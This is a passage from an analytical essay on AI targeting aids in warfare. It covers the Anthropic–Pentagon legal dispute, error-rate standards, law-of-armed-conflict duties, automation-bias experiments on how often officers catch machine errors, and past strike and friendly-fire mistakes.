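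Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, called his concerns "understandable", and gave him three days to accept the new terms. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers who might sabotage or subvert military systems. The Pentagon relied on two laws for this designation, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. On 27 August, a California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law, allowing it to keep removing Claude (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

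According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using models "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, did not think Congress had meant the law to punish "honest and upfront" restrictions. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing seemed likely.

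Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough for a weapon, but the cases produced some evidence on reliability. At a hearing in May, two of the Washington judges called the model "unpredictable" and a "black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They took this as support for the Pentagon. In California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. If so, unpredictability is just as good a reason to be careful with the models that replaced it.

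The California ruling also describes how the Pentagon and cloud companies evaluate each new Claude model before use. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with baseline results and human responses. This is close to the comparative standard, but Khlaaf and West would want to know which hazards the prompts covered.

Horowitz agrees with Anthropic about language models but thinks the dispute was unnecessary. He told Schneider that the Pentagon was not building autonomous weapons around such models and, as far as he knew, had not asked for any. An autonomous weapon usually has to work without a data link, so a model that runs only in a remote data centre could hardly control one. Horowitz is probably right about what the Pentagon wanted that winter. But Michael was negotiating with the next 20 years in mind, and he said he needed a partner on autonomy because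 "someday it'll be real". Neither side proposed a stricter test for the work Claude was already doing.

### Keeping a worse system in service

A fixed standard can keep a worse system in use. Suppose again that analysts misidentify 8 vehicles in 100 and new software misidentifies 5. If the safety case takes a year to prepare and analysts examine 10,000 vehicles that year, the delay causes 300 extra mistakes.

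The year's work might also uncover a serious fault that users would otherwise miss. If the chance that the software has such a fault is one in ten, the fault would have to add more than 30 mistakes per 100 vehicles to justify the delay. That is a large increase, but Maven's share of correct identifications fell by about that much in bad weather. If the chance is one in two, 6 extra mistakes per 100 are enough. The argument for waiting therefore depends on how likely a hidden fault is, and it is strongest for a model whose developers cannot list the ways it fails.

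Khlaaf and West's rules would apply to the new model but not to the analysts, for whom nobody has written a safety case. A government could instead set a threshold for the strike itself, whether analysts or software identified the target. If neither met it, the commander would not strike the warehouse yard. Holding off is often possible when the target is a building, and it removes much of the objection to a fixed standard, because the worse system would not go on striking either. It does not work against an incoming missile, because withholding the better defence would mean more deaths. A government under attack would probably drop the limit, as the Pentagon did with cluster munitions.

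A fixed standard could also be stricter for some tasks than for others. If a model only warns that a building may be a school, and it misses one, the staff are no worse off than before, unless they have stopped checking for themselves. A model that proposes buildings to bomb can lead to a strike that nobody would otherwise have considered. Regulators could therefore be fairly quick to approve the warnings that Lewis and Ilachinski want, and demand far more evidence for the proposals. Khlaaf and West's emphasis on defined uses suggests a similar approach, although they admit that agreeing on tolerances can take years or decades, far longer than the Pentagon's 30-day target allows.

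### When a person approves the target

Anthropic and the Pentagon both treated human approval as a reason to ask less of the model. That is reasonable as far as it goes, but how much less to ask depends on how many of the model's mistakes people catch. For the same number of strikes:

tolerable error rate for an aid = tolerable error rate for an autonomous weapon ÷ share of errors that people miss

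Suppose a government would accept an autonomous weapon that chose the wrong target once in 1,000 times. If officers catch nine in ten of a targeting aid's mistakes, the aid can be wrong 10 times in 1,000 and do no more harm than the weapon. If they catch half, it can be wrong twice in 1,000. If they catch only one in ten, the limit is about 1.1 in 1,000, almost the same as for the weapon.

Some researchers would ignore the distinction when deciding which systems need close scrutiny. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) propose stricter oversight wherever modern AI is essential to a system and helps to decide or advise on lethal force, "with or without human oversight". They worry, for instance, that a model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert,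 and that commanders may defer to faulty advice. Their rule would cover Maven, but the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons probably does not.

It would not require an aid to meet the same pass mark as a weapon, and the formula shows why the marks should sometimes differ. But an official who wants a lower mark for the aid has to measure how many of its mistakes officers catch. If officers miss most of them, a model too unreliable to fire a weapon is also too unreliable to choose its targets.

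## The view that no error rate settles the matter

Many lawyers and human rights groups reject both a comparison with the existing system and a fixed pass mark as the final test of a targeting aid. The law of armed conflict imposes duties for each attack, and an army that is right 99 times in 100 must still carry them out in every attack. No treaty sets an acceptable percentage of wrong targets.

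### What an attacker has to do

Under the basic duty of distinction, attackers must always distinguish civilians and civilian objects from military objectives, and may aim only at the latter. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, adds that whoever plans or decides on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. The United States never joined the protocol, but Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, thinks the rule is probably also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

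"Feasible" means practicable, taking into account both military and humanitarian considerations. Wolf reads this to mean that an attacker must take a precaution if the benefit to civilians outweighs the military burden, such as delay or extra staff. Suppose an aid nominates 200 vehicles, and an extra hour of checking would halve the number of wrong nominations. The check would remove 20 harmless vehicles from the list if 20% of the nominations were wrong, but only one if 1% were. The law might well require the check in the first case but not in the second.

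Even if the lorry in the warehouse yard is a launcher, the attack must still be proportionate. It is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Suppose a family of four lives above the warehouse. Killing them might be lawful if the launcher is about to fire on a city, and unlawful if it has been broken for months. Under the reasonable-commander test, lawyers judge such decisions against what a trained and competent commander would have decided in good faith, in the same conditions and with the same information.

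The legal test applies to the commander's decision rather than its result. A strike that kills a family can be lawful if the commander had good reason to think the building was empty, and a strike that kills nobody can be unlawful if the commander expected it to kill many civilians. Counting wrong strikes would misclassify both. The test also applies to each attack separately, so it does little to limit the total harm when an aid lets a force carry out ten times as many strikes.

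Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, worries that software will reduce this judgment to a calculation. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) traces the problem to a practice older than AI, the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, which is the number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may go ahead without higher-level approval. The United States and some allies used such values against the Islamic State. Dorsey objects that the law requires a fresh judgment for each strike, and that an aid that produces casualty estimates quickly will tempt commanders to approve any strike under the limit. An early estimate may also influence a commander after new information has made it obsolete.

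A cutoff for civilian deaths is defensible if it only determines who must approve a strike, because it sends the worst cases to senior officers. It becomes a substitute for the law when nobody weighs the cases below it. In a passage Dorsey quotes, an Israeli operator told +972 Magazine that forces could bomb anyone who had recently worn a Hamas uniform, with up to 20 civilian deaths, "even without special permission".

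The case against error rates is also strongest for proportionality, because there are no agreed correct answers to check an aid against. Engineers can compare its estimate of the number of people in a building with the number who were there, but they cannot check in the same way its judgment of whether the expected civilian harm is "excessive". They could measure how often the aid agreed with a panel of experienced commanders, but this would show only that its judgments were conventional.

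Dorsey's further claim, that algorithms cannot deal with ambiguity, is weaker. A classifier's score expresses uncertainty, and a current language model can set out both sides of a proportionality question. The better argument is that the law assigns the decision to people, however well a program could argue the question.

### A score and a person

Objectors also say that a statistic cannot replace a judgment about a particular person. Wolf illustrates the problem with Lavender, a system that, according to +972 Magazine, rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Anyone above a chosen threshold became a proposed target, and the operator reportedly checked only that the person was male. Wolf notes that the facts are disputed and doesn't assume the report is accurate.

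The reported signs of militancy included frequent changes of phone or address and being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant. None of these makes anyone a lawful target. They are proxies for membership of an armed group, but people who flee bombing also change address. Even if 90 of every 100 people with a given score are fighters, the attacker still has to find out whether the particular person being targeted is one. Article 50 of the protocol says that in case of doubt a person counts as a civilian, but does not specify how much doubt is enough.

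The usual reply is that human commanders rely on probabilities too. Wolf points out that even a uniform is a proxy for belonging to the enemy's forces, which is what makes a soldier a lawful target. An analyst who sees a long tube on a lorry and calls it a launcher is also generalising from lorries seen before.

The reply is right about evidence, but it doesn't remove the duty to look further. If a drone could easily settle the matter in ten minutes, the attacker must still send it, even with a score of 99. When nothing more can be learned in time, the decision rests on a probability, whether an analyst or a program estimated it.

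Someone also has to choose the threshold. In one of Wolf's examples, 99 per cent of the people who show every proxy are fighters, but only half of all fighters show every one. If there are 1,000 fighters, a threshold that requires every proxy lists 500 of them and about 5 civilians. Suppose a looser threshold lists 800 fighters, but one in ten people on the list is a civilian. That list includes about 89 civilians. A commander cannot determine from any statistic whether adding 300 fighters to a target list justifies adding 84 civilians.

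Wolf still thinks error rates matter a great deal in law. His first suggested precaution for choosing proxies is to measure how many wrong nominations they produce, because without that figure nobody can weigh the benefit of further checks. An extremely high share of wrong nominations can rule out an aid if operators do not correct them, because using it may amount to an indiscriminate attack. But even a low error rate can't make a particular strike lawful.

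This argument applies to aids as much as to autonomous weapons, because the duty to verify falls on whoever plans or decides the attack, whatever tool they use. It often appears alongside a different argument, about ability. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), for example, warns that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants and would miss subtle signs of what people intend. Good enough test results could refute that claim, so it is closer to Amodei's objection that the models are not yet reliable.

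### Who answers for a mistake

Hardly anyone disputes that a machine cannot stand trial or be punished. In March 2026 the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed a draft UN text for recognising that responsibility cannot pass to machines. The dispute is about whether a person will, in practice, answer for what the machine does. Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons are so opaque and unpredictable that it would be difficult to hold their operators or developers to account.

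The objection can also apply to a targeting aid, even though a person still approves each strike, because the reasonable-commander test depends on the information the officer had. If the screen labelled a fuel tanker "launcher, 0.97" and the army had called the software reliable, an officer who approved the strike may have acted reasonably. The developers did not order the attack, and the official who fielded the aid followed the rules, so everyone involved has an excuse.

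Gaps in responsibility existed before AI. Central Command disciplined nobody for the Patriot shootdowns, and an officer misled by a human informant has much the same defence as one misled by an aid. An aid may widen these gaps by speeding up targeting, because an officer with 14 seconds per target can sign off on it but hardly has time to judge it. An army could narrow them by making named people answerable for the threshold, the pace and the decision to field the aid. A lower error rate would reduce the number of mistakes but would not settle who is responsible for those that remain.

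### People chosen by software

The argument from dignity applies even if the machine never makes a mistake. On this view, killing in war is tolerable only if a human being has recognised the victim as a person and decided to kill them. Software only matches a pattern, so letting it choose whom to kill is wrong even when the victim is a fighter whom soldiers may lawfully kill.

Dorsey comes close to this view when she warns that casualty limits may reduce civilians to "mere data points, rather than living, breathing beings". She adds that operators who stop seeing civilians as human may accept their deaths more easily. That is a prediction about behaviour, and it could be false even if the moral claim is true.

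The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, partly on ethical grounds. It also objects on practical grounds that the users of such weapons are unlikely to know who or what they will hit, or when and where (*A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, 2026).

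A critic can point out that artillery crews have long fired at map coordinates without seeing anyone, and that it is hard to see why a death chosen by a program is less dignified than one from a distant gun. The people a more accurate machine would have spared also have dignity. Defenders of the view can answer that, with artillery, a person decided to fire. That is a real difference, but it makes dignity depend on a decision the victim will probably never know about.

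How far this argument applies to an aid depends on what the aid selects and what the officer does. It barely applies to software that looks for launchers, even though launchers have crews. It applies much more directly to an aid that names people. An operator who checks only that the person is male has effectively left the choice to the machine. Giving the officer enough time, evidence and authority to refuse largely answers the argument. Dorsey cites a similar view from the ICRC's law and policy blog, where Wen Zhou and Anna Rosalie Greipl write that aids can provide valuable input to legally required decisions but should never replace human judgment.

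### When the law may require the aid

The duty of precaution can also support using AI. Wolf applies the duty to the choice of method, such as whether analysts work alone or with an aid. In his example, analysts working alone make fewer mistakes but are slower, so an army may have to accept the delay. He adds that an aid is not inherently less accurate.

In the reverse case, analysts wrongly nominate 5 vehicles in 100, while an aid the army already owns wrongly nominates 2 and is faster. Using the aid would then protect civilians with no obvious military disadvantage, so it is feasible on Wolf's definition, and the army would need a good reason not to use it. Arkin reaches a similar conclusion on moral grounds in his argument for law-abiding robots.

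This is a good argument against refusing every aid on principle, but it holds only if the aid is more accurate for the targets and conditions in question, which takes evidence to show. It is also a much weaker reason to buy an aid than to use one that is already available.

A duty to use the aid also does not imply a right to remove the analysts. If they review the aid's nominations and reject half of the wrong ones, the error rate falls from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100. An attacker who must do everything feasible may therefore have to use both, unless the review takes too much time or too many staff. The case is simplest for the warning aids that Lewis and Ilachinski propose, because the main drawback of those aids is false warnings.

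### What states agreed in Geneva

In November 2026 governments met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate new rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision.

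On 21 November, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, leaving open whether it would be binding. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a draft from about 2:00 that morning still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but that both were gone by 3:30, after Russia objected. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding agreement.

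The agreement is about lethal autonomous weapons, so it does not cover an ordinary targeting aid. An expert group's report of 4 September, which the new talks are to build on, describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without a human operator intervening. A system that cannot fire unless an officer approves each strike falls outside this description.

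The boundary is less clear when software supplies data to a weapon that can also fire by itself. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari, argues that the looser wording that replaced this might cover an analysis program in a network of sensors and weapons merely because it could contribute to an autonomous attack. The group's chair maintained that the new wording means much the same as the old.

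According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained that whether a system qualifies depends on what it can do, not on what its designers meant it for. On that reading, a weapon with an auto-fire mode would seem to qualify even while its crew keeps it in manual mode. The chair also said that a system still qualifies if people choose only a class of targets and the system picks the individual ones. A commander who sets a weapon to attack any launcher in a valley has therefore not selected the targets in the sense the chair meant.

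Turkey said at the same session that the text's references to human judgment and control set no new legal standards. Dorsey wants governments to discuss decision aids as well, for instance in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. Until they reach an agreement on these aids, the existing rules on distinction, precautions and proportionality apply to strikes recommended by Maven.

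## Do operators catch the machine's mistakes?

The law leaves the decision to strike to a person, and defenders of targeting aids usually count that person's approval as a safeguard. Its value depends on the *catch rate*, the share of wrong recommendations that people stop. There is no public catch rate for Maven or for the staff work it replaced, but experiments on cadets and civilians give a rough idea of what it could be. A low catch rate can reverse a comparison between two systems.

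### A more accurate machine with more wrong strikes

Suppose that under an old process, analysts nominate vehicles as targets and 5 per cent of their nominations are wrong. The analysts work slowly and a reviewing officer questions them, so the review stops 80 per cent of their mistakes. A new aid is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, but the officer stops only 30 per cent of its mistakes.

As with Patriot, only the mistakes that the officer misses lead to wrong strikes.

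| Per 1,000 nominations | Wrong | Stopped | Wrong strikes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old process | 50 | 40 | 10 | 1% |
| New aid | 20 | 6 | 14 | 1.4% |

The new aid makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the old process but causes 40 per cent more wrong strikes. The officer would have to stop half of the aid's mistakes to bring wrong strikes down to the old level.

These figures are invented, but much of a fall from 80 to 30 per cent could happen without anyone becoming careless. Suppose 40 of the analysts' 50 mistakes were obvious, such as a bus labelled as a launcher, and the officer caught them all. The other 10 were tankers that looked just like launchers, and the officer missed them all. Now suppose the new aid avoids 30 of the obvious mistakes and none of the hard ones. It makes 20 mistakes, and the officer catches the 10 obvious ones. The error rate has dropped from 5 to 2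 per cent and the catch rate from 80 to 50 per cent, but the same 10 tankers get bombed. If the officer also pays less attention because the aid is nearly always right, the new system lets more mistakes through than the old one.

In *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), C. Anthony Pfaff of the US Army War College cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it. That can be true only up to a point. In the example, once the aid's error rate is below 1 per cent, it beats the old process even if the officer approves everything without reading it.

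### Friend or foe in ten seconds

Michael Horowitz, who defends the comparative standard, has also studied how people respond to a machine's advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to identify aircraft in pictures. They learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised on five pictures with feedback. Then they identified ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features hidden. After most answers they received a second opinion, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

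Respondents changed 23 per cent of their answers. When an AI advised them, people who had got all five practice pictures wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for people who had got all five right. But most respondents could barely do the task. The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, and guessing by coin toss would average 2.5.

Cadets did better than civilians on the same test. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave it to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. The cadets changed 14 per cent of their answers and the civilians changed 23 per cent.

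Neither figure is a catch rate, but together with the practice scores they allow a rough estimate. Random advice contradicts people about half the time. If hardly anyone changed an answer that the adviser agreed with, the civilians gave way in about 46 per cent of disagreements and the cadets in about 28 per cent. With only two possible labels, a person catches an error by getting the aircraft right and then sticking to that answer:

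catch rate ≈ share right without help × share of disagreements in which the person holds firm

| | Right in practice | Answers changed | Gave way when contradicted (estimate) | Catch rate (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 52% | 23% | 46% | 28% |
| Cadets | 77% | 14% | 28% | 55% |

The estimate assumes that people deferred to the machine as readily when they were right as when they were wrong, which probably makes it too low. It also assumes that they performed as well under pressure as they did during practice, and this probably pushes it too high.

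Skill matters as much as trust. A cadet who never deferred to the machine would still approve about 23 wrong labels in 100, by making the same mistake as the machine. Kahn and colleagues count a case as automation bias only if someone changes a right answer to a wrong one. By that measure, the civilians followed bad advice from the AI in 9 per cent of the easier trials. The advice was wrong in only about half of those trials, so the figure is about 18 per cent of the wrong recommendations. The measure leaves out everyone whose first answer was wrong.

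Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training in warfare and AI made them better judges of when to trust a machine, though they say they cannot prove it. The practice scores suggest a simpler explanation, that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. If that is the main reason, an army that hands identification over to software may gradually catch a smaller share of the software's mistakes. Pfaff warns that people's skills can decay when they rely on AI, and an officer who has not identified a launcher unaided for three years is badly placed to notice when the software mistakes something else for one.

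The cadets deferred to the AI only slightly more often than to a human analyst, and the difference was not statistically significant. In the nine-country survey, a human analyst described as thoroughly trained changed the most minds. These results help the defenders of targeting aids, because they suggest that officers may defer to a trusted analyst as readily as to a program. We therefore can't assume that the old process stops 80 per cent of its mistakes.

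### Deciding whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had participants tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation that left them uncertain, and decide whether to kill. A robot then gave its opinion, disagreeing at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identifications and their decisions. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen. In a second experiment, people trusted the most humanlike robot modestly more than the least humanlike one.

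"Overtrust" is perhaps a little harsh. The participants could not have known that the robot's objections were random, and it is sensible to reconsider when an apparently competent colleague disagrees. But an officer is in much the same position when a new model is added to Maven and nobody yet knows how it fails.

People sometimes trust machines too little. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants with a robot adviser often questioned its moral authority. "He is a computer program and does not know moral correctness," one wrote. Those who agreed with the advice gave their own reasons, and none mentioned following it blindly. That is encouraging, although people don't always notice or admit that advice has swayed them. They can also doubt a computer's morals and still believe it when it identifies a man as a fighter. For a targeting aid,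 trust in the identification is the bigger worry, because an officer can weigh civilian deaths conscientiously and still be wrong about who is in the building.

Distrusting the machine can also cause deaths, especially when its output is a warning. Officials reportedly ignored alerts to re-verify old intelligence before the Minab strike. A catch rate is therefore incomplete without a count of the correct recommendations that people reject, since an officer who rejected everything would catch every error but be of no use.

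### What raises or lowers the catch rate

Time pressure makes people more likely to defer to the machine, though the effect was small in the nine-country survey. Respondents switched about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined shorter time limits with more hidden features, so the effect of time pressure alone is unknown. The effect is probably larger in a headquarters, because survey respondents had all the evidence, whereas an officer who doubts a label has to find another image or call somebody. Sankar's figures for Maven imply 14 seconds per target, which leaves hardly any time to do either.

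But more time doesn't guarantee more checking. In a 2024 paper on automation bias, Kahn and colleagues describe how the British Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters because its accounting software showed missing money. Investigators were under no time pressure, but they found it easier to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves than that the software was faulty.

By reducing workload, automation can free people to check more carefully, but it may not prevent automation bias. In one laboratory comparison, three aids with different degrees of automation all reduced workload and improved performance. But people showed automation bias with every aid, and those using the most automated one had trouble returning to manual control. Engineers who tested an aid for redirecting the US Navy's Tomahawk missiles in flight also found a potential for automation bias, and concluded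 that more automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance.

Knowing a little about AI may be worse than knowing nothing. In the nine-country survey, people with the least AI background had about a 20 per cent chance of switching their answer on an AI's advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people who knew somewhat more, then fell to 16 per cent for those who knew the most. These figures don't measure mistakes, because switching is sometimes right. But Horowitz and Kahn also looked at how well people used the advice. Among respondents who had done poorly during practice, the share of good decisions rose with AI background, from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent. A short introductory course might leave officers in the middle group, trusting the software without knowing enough to question it.

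What officers hear about an aid's testing also matters. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was still being tested. The advice was equally unreliable under both descriptions, so the cadets were trusting the description. Kahn and colleagues take the difference as a sign of well-judged trust, and in real life it often would be. But if a programme office passes off a vendor's benchmark as extensive testing, officers trained to respect test results may be the ones who check least. A displayed score such as "launcher, 0.97" could have a similar effect, but neither experiment showed people one.

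Explanations are a less dependable remedy than they seem. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the designs that work best make users think critically and check the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. The aircraft experiments included a safeguard of this kind, because respondents had to give their own answer before seeing the advice. An officer who opens a list of nominations sees the machine's label first, so officers in a real headquarters may do worse than the estimate of 55 per cent for cadets suggests.

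A second reviewer can help a great deal, but only if the two reviewers miss different things. Two people who each independently catch 55 per cent of errors will together catch about 80 per cent. If both look at the same blurred image with the same label, they may catch little more than one would alone, as when two Patriot batteries reported the same false missile.

A good aid's errors are rare, which is the hardest condition to reproduce in a laboratory. The advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong half the time, whereas an officer using the aid in the example would see about 49 correct nominations for every wrong one. A review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Drivers behave similarly. Before the first fatal American crash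 involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the company's president, Jon McNeill, tested the system and reported missing his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

The absence of a warning can also mislead people. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The aircraft experiments tested only errors of commission. If software checks targets against a list of schools and shows no warning, staff may conclude that there is no school, when in fact there is one that nobody entered on the list.

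### The September hearing

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). They apparently spoke to the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, which describes the session in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The five witnesses at that session came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

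Several campaign groups go further than the witnesses in a joint statement in the commission's record, which Amnesty International USA published. They reject the idea that a "human in the loop" can at present prevent the lethal consequences of faster targeting, and warn that the process may become rubber-stamping. The experiments support the witnesses' cautious wording more than the groups' position. If cadets can catch something like half of a machine's errors, human approval misses many errors but is still worth having. The groups would probably answer that they also object to how these systems change military operations as a whole.

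No Pentagon official was on the witness list, so the closest thing to an official reply is the government's earlier statements elsewhere. At talks on autonomous weapons in March, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. The delegation argued that this wording suited a flexible standard, since the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and the mission. At a Senate hearing that spring, Hegseth said "We absolutely have to stay ahead" and included "targeting cycles" among the uses of AI he had put at the forefront, according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026).

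The American delegation has a reasonable case for flexibility, because an officer defending a ship cannot check as much as one choosing buildings to strike next week. But good faith describes only the officer's intentions, and an officer who sincerely believes a wrong label after looking at it for 14 seconds has acted in good faith without catching the mistake.

Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill from July, sponsored by two Democrats and a Republican, that would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" whenever an AI-enabled weapon is meant to kill. The witnesses' doubts about current practice apply to that requirement too. The bill would also make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. This is a better idea because it makes the officer look for other evidence instead of rechecking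 the same label. But it depends on the source being right, and an officer who checked the outdated database behind the Minab strike would have found the same error there.

### A trial with planted errors

Hawley's approach calls for a trial in which ordinary officers work at the pace of a real campaign. Testers could measure the catch rate in that trial by planting known errors among the nominations. Suppose 20 serving officers each review 250 nominations, 5 of which are wrong, matching the 2 per cent error rate from the example. The 100 planted errors would be enough to estimate the catch rate to within about 10 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if a few officers do much better than the rest. Each officer would need a little over eight hours at two minutes per nomination, or just under an hour at 14 seconds. Testers could run the trial at both speeds, with different officers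 at each, to see how the faster pace affects the catch rate.

Testers should take the planted errors from the aid's own recorded mistakes, in the proportions in which it makes them. Obvious invented errors, such as buses labelled as launchers, would make officers seem better at catching mistakes than they are. Officers should know that errors are possible, as they would in service, but not how many there are. They also need their usual access to other intelligence, and testers should count how many genuine launchers the officers reject. A second group of officers would review the analysts' nominations, with the analysts' own mistakes left in.

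People are more alert when they know they are being tested, so the trial would probably overstate how many errors the officers catch. Hiding the planted errors in a long exercise would help, as would repeating the trial after the officers had used the aid for a month and seen how rarely it was wrong.

The method needs targets whose true identity the testers know. Pfaff separates questions of identity, such as whether a vehicle is a launcher, from predictions of an enemy's intentions, which people may still dispute after the event. Testers can plant a mislabeled fuel tanker, but planting a wrong battle plan is much harder, because a plan's outcome doesn't reliably show whether the plan was good.

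For launchers, the trial would cost far less than almost any other Army test. If the analysts' process again let through 1 wrong target per 100 nominations, officers using the aid would have to stop about 50 of its 100 errors to do as well. If they stopped only 30, the Army could slow approvals or have officers record their own identification before seeing the machine's, then repeat the trial before moving the analysts to other work.

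## Do AI aids make fewer mistakes than what they replace?

The evidence on whether AI aids make fewer mistakes consists of accident inquiries, a few published tests and death counts. A comparison also needs an error rate for the people and older machines that the aids replace, but armed forces have seldom counted their own mistakes.

### How often the existing system gets it wrong

In the first 20 years of its war on terror, the United States carried out more than 91,000 air strikes in seven conflict zones and killed up to 48,308 civilians, according to an analysis by the British monitoring group Airwars that the Pulitzer Center cites. The upper estimate is about one civilian death for every two strikes. This ratio is not an error rate, because the death count combines bystanders with people mistaken for fighters, and a single bad strike can kill dozens.

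Lewis and Ilachinski come closer with their finding that about half of the harmful incidents in Afghanistan began with mistaken identity. Turning that into an error rate requires knowing what share of strikes harmed civilians. If 4 strikes in 100 did, about 2 in 100 were aimed at the wrong people, and if 20 in 100 did, about 10 were.

The number of mistakes the existing system makes is in dispute. A 2020 study cited by the Pulitzer Center found that most reported incidents since 2001 had gone uninvestigated. For Somalia, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths from American action at 91 to 167, while the US military has confirmed 5. The existing system looks 18 to 33 times safer by the military's count than by Airwars'. If testers searched hard for an aid's mistakes but used the military's own count for the staff it replaced, the aid could look worse even if it made far fewer.

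Inquiries into individual strikes show how mistakes happen. The Intercept (2023) published a Pentagon investigation of a 2018 drone strike in Somalia. A task force had spent months developing a target, then mistook a woman and child for a man. The investigators found that the task force had followed standard procedures. Maven had reached Somalia a few months before the strike, so it isn't safe to count this as an error made without AI.

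The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021 is a clearer case. Maven played no part in it, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. An American drone team followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, mistook the driver for an Islamic State bomber, and killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, blamed confirmation bias, errors in execution and poor communication, and found no breach of the law of war. He also found that someone looking for a child could have seen one on the video two minutes before the strike.

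One member of the Maven team has argued that the ten people killed in the Kabul strike would have lived if Google's withdrawal had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. That is possible but not obvious. The team in Kabul could see the car clearly but misjudged what the driver was doing, so software that correctly labelled the car "vehicle" would not have helped. Software that detected the child might have stopped the strike, if someone had acted on the warning in the two minutes left.

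### Friendly fire from 2024 to 2026

Friendly fire is easier to count than civilian harm, because a military knows when it has lost one of its own aircraft. On 22 December 2024, in the Red Sea, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s that its crew mistook for anti-ship missiles. It shot down one and narrowly missed the other. The Navy's inquiry concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted in Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*). In its summary, reproduced by Seawaves, the Navy also blamed too little joint training with the rest of the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that nobody objected firmly enough.

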